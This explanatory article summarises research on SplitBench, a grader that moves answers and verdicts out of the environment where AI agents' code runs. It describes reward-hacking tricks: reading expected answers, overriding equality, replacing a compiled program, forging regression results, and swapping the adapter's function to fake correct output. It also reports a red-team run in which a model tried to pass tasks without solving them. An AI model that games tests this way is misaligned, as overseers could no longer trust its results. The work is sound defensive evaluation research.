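Houlamy and colleagues built a grading framework, SplitBench, on this idea. They assume that submitted code may take complete control of the environment it runs in, so they keep the expected answers and the pass/fail decision outside it.

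For the example repository, grading would work roughly like this:

1. The agent writes `solution.py` in its own environment, which then shuts down. SplitBench collects the files the agent changed, but only from the directories where the task allows changes.
2. SplitBench copies these files onto a fresh copy of the original environment, without network access.
3. A trusted program outside, called the Oracle, sends the sample orders without their answers.
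4. A small program inside, the adapter, passes each order to `total()` and returns the results as JSON.
5. SplitBench checks the size and format of the results, and the Oracle compares them with the expected answers.

There is now no `tests/expected.json` for the submission to open, whatever path it computes. If `total()` searches the call stack, it finds the adapter's variables, which include the orders but no answers. A custom `==` method has no effect because the comparison takes place elsewhere, on plain numbers. The submission can replace functions in the adapter or take it over completely, but it can't pass by falsely reporting success, because the adapter has to send the Oracle totals rather than a verdict.

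Each test, or group of tests that the original benchmark runs together, gets a fresh environment because code run in a shared environment can tamper with other programs being tested. For example, one benchmark task asks for a single file that works as both a Python and a C program. Its original tests run both versions in the same environment, so the Python version could replace the compiled C program with one that prints the expected answer.

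Moving the tests to a separate container isn't enough to protect grading if the verdict still comes from the place where the agent's code runs. Houlamy and colleagues cite Zeng and colleagues, who moved the tests this way for tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Their strongest attacker, which could read the grading code, still succeeded in 63 percent of its attempts.

The Oracle must also treat the returned values as untrusted. During the project, a reviewer found that one Oracle reserved memory based on a number from the submission, so a huge number could have crashed the grader's machine. SplitBench now limits the memory and running time of every Oracle.

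### Converting 202 existing tasks

To test whether existing benchmarks could use this design, the researchers tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark of longer programming projects. For each task, one AI agent rewrote the grading and another looked for ways to break it. The researchers converted 180 tasks (68 of 89 from Terminal-Bench and 112 of 113 from DeepSWE) at a median cost of about $10 each.

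The design ruled out 14 of the other 22 tasks. Some required a running service or special system privileges, and four set a speed target. A submission that controls its environment also controls the clock, so the Oracle can't verify a reported time. The same problem would exclude performance benchmarks like the one by Ma and colleagues. The remaining eight failed for other reasons, such as their size or a reference solution that didn't pass the task's own tests.

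The converted tasks usually gave honest work the same verdict as the originals. Two commercial coding agents attempted every task, and the researchers ran both graders on the same files. The verdicts agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7 percent. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed or added test files, which the original grader ran and SplitBench ignored. In five others, the tests had crashed and the original grader counted them as passed. The last disagreement involved a program whose result depended on timing.

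The comparison leaves out five tasks that can't be judged from a copy of the files. It also leaves out seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because of an error in two conversions. If all seven counted as disagreements, agreement would still be 98.2 percent.

The separation is incomplete in many of the converted tasks. DeepSWE tasks often include regression tests, sometimes thousands, which check that existing features still work. For 87 of the 112 DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench accepts these tests' results as reported from inside the submission's environment, so a submission could forge them. The submission would still need correct values for the tests of the new feature.

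### Attacks with full knowledge of the grading code

The researchers then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to pass each task without solving it. In one set of attempts, the model received only a description of SplitBench. In the other, it could also read the adapter and the Oracle's code, but not the expected answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. The rest ended as follows:

| Result | Description only | Full knowledge |
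|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because of weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed because of a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

Weak tests account for 33 of the 42 passes with full knowledge. In one task, the agent has to count the tokens (pieces of text) in a dataset and write the number to a file. The original test only checks that the right number appears somewhere in the file, so the attacker wrote every number below ten million. Separating the processes cannot prevent this, because the file satisfies the test.

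The zero in the last row is encouraging but limited evidence. The attacker made only one attempt per task at each level of knowledge. The researchers also told it not to try to escape its container or attack the network components, because the model's safeguards would otherwise have stopped it. The experiment therefore tested the grading design but not the isolation underneath it.

The paper's second result needs more caution because SplitBench's score was bound to be zero. Of 429 attacks written during the conversions, the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none, but the researchers admitted a conversion to the benchmark only if it rejected every attack written for it. The 230 accepted attacks are better evidence, since they show how easily submitted code can influence the original graders.

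The three faked implementations again exploited a shared process. The adapter has to load the submission to run it, so the submitted code can change how the adapter behaves. One task was to make a library reject header values that contain line breaks. The submission left the library unchanged and replaced the adapter's function with one that looked for a line break and reported a rejection. The Oracle received the right values and could not trace their source. Houlamy and colleagues suggest that people or automated monitors review the stored files and the agent's transcript, where the replacement is visible. They add that a person should decide what to do about it, because the agent writes the transcript and could mislead a monitor.
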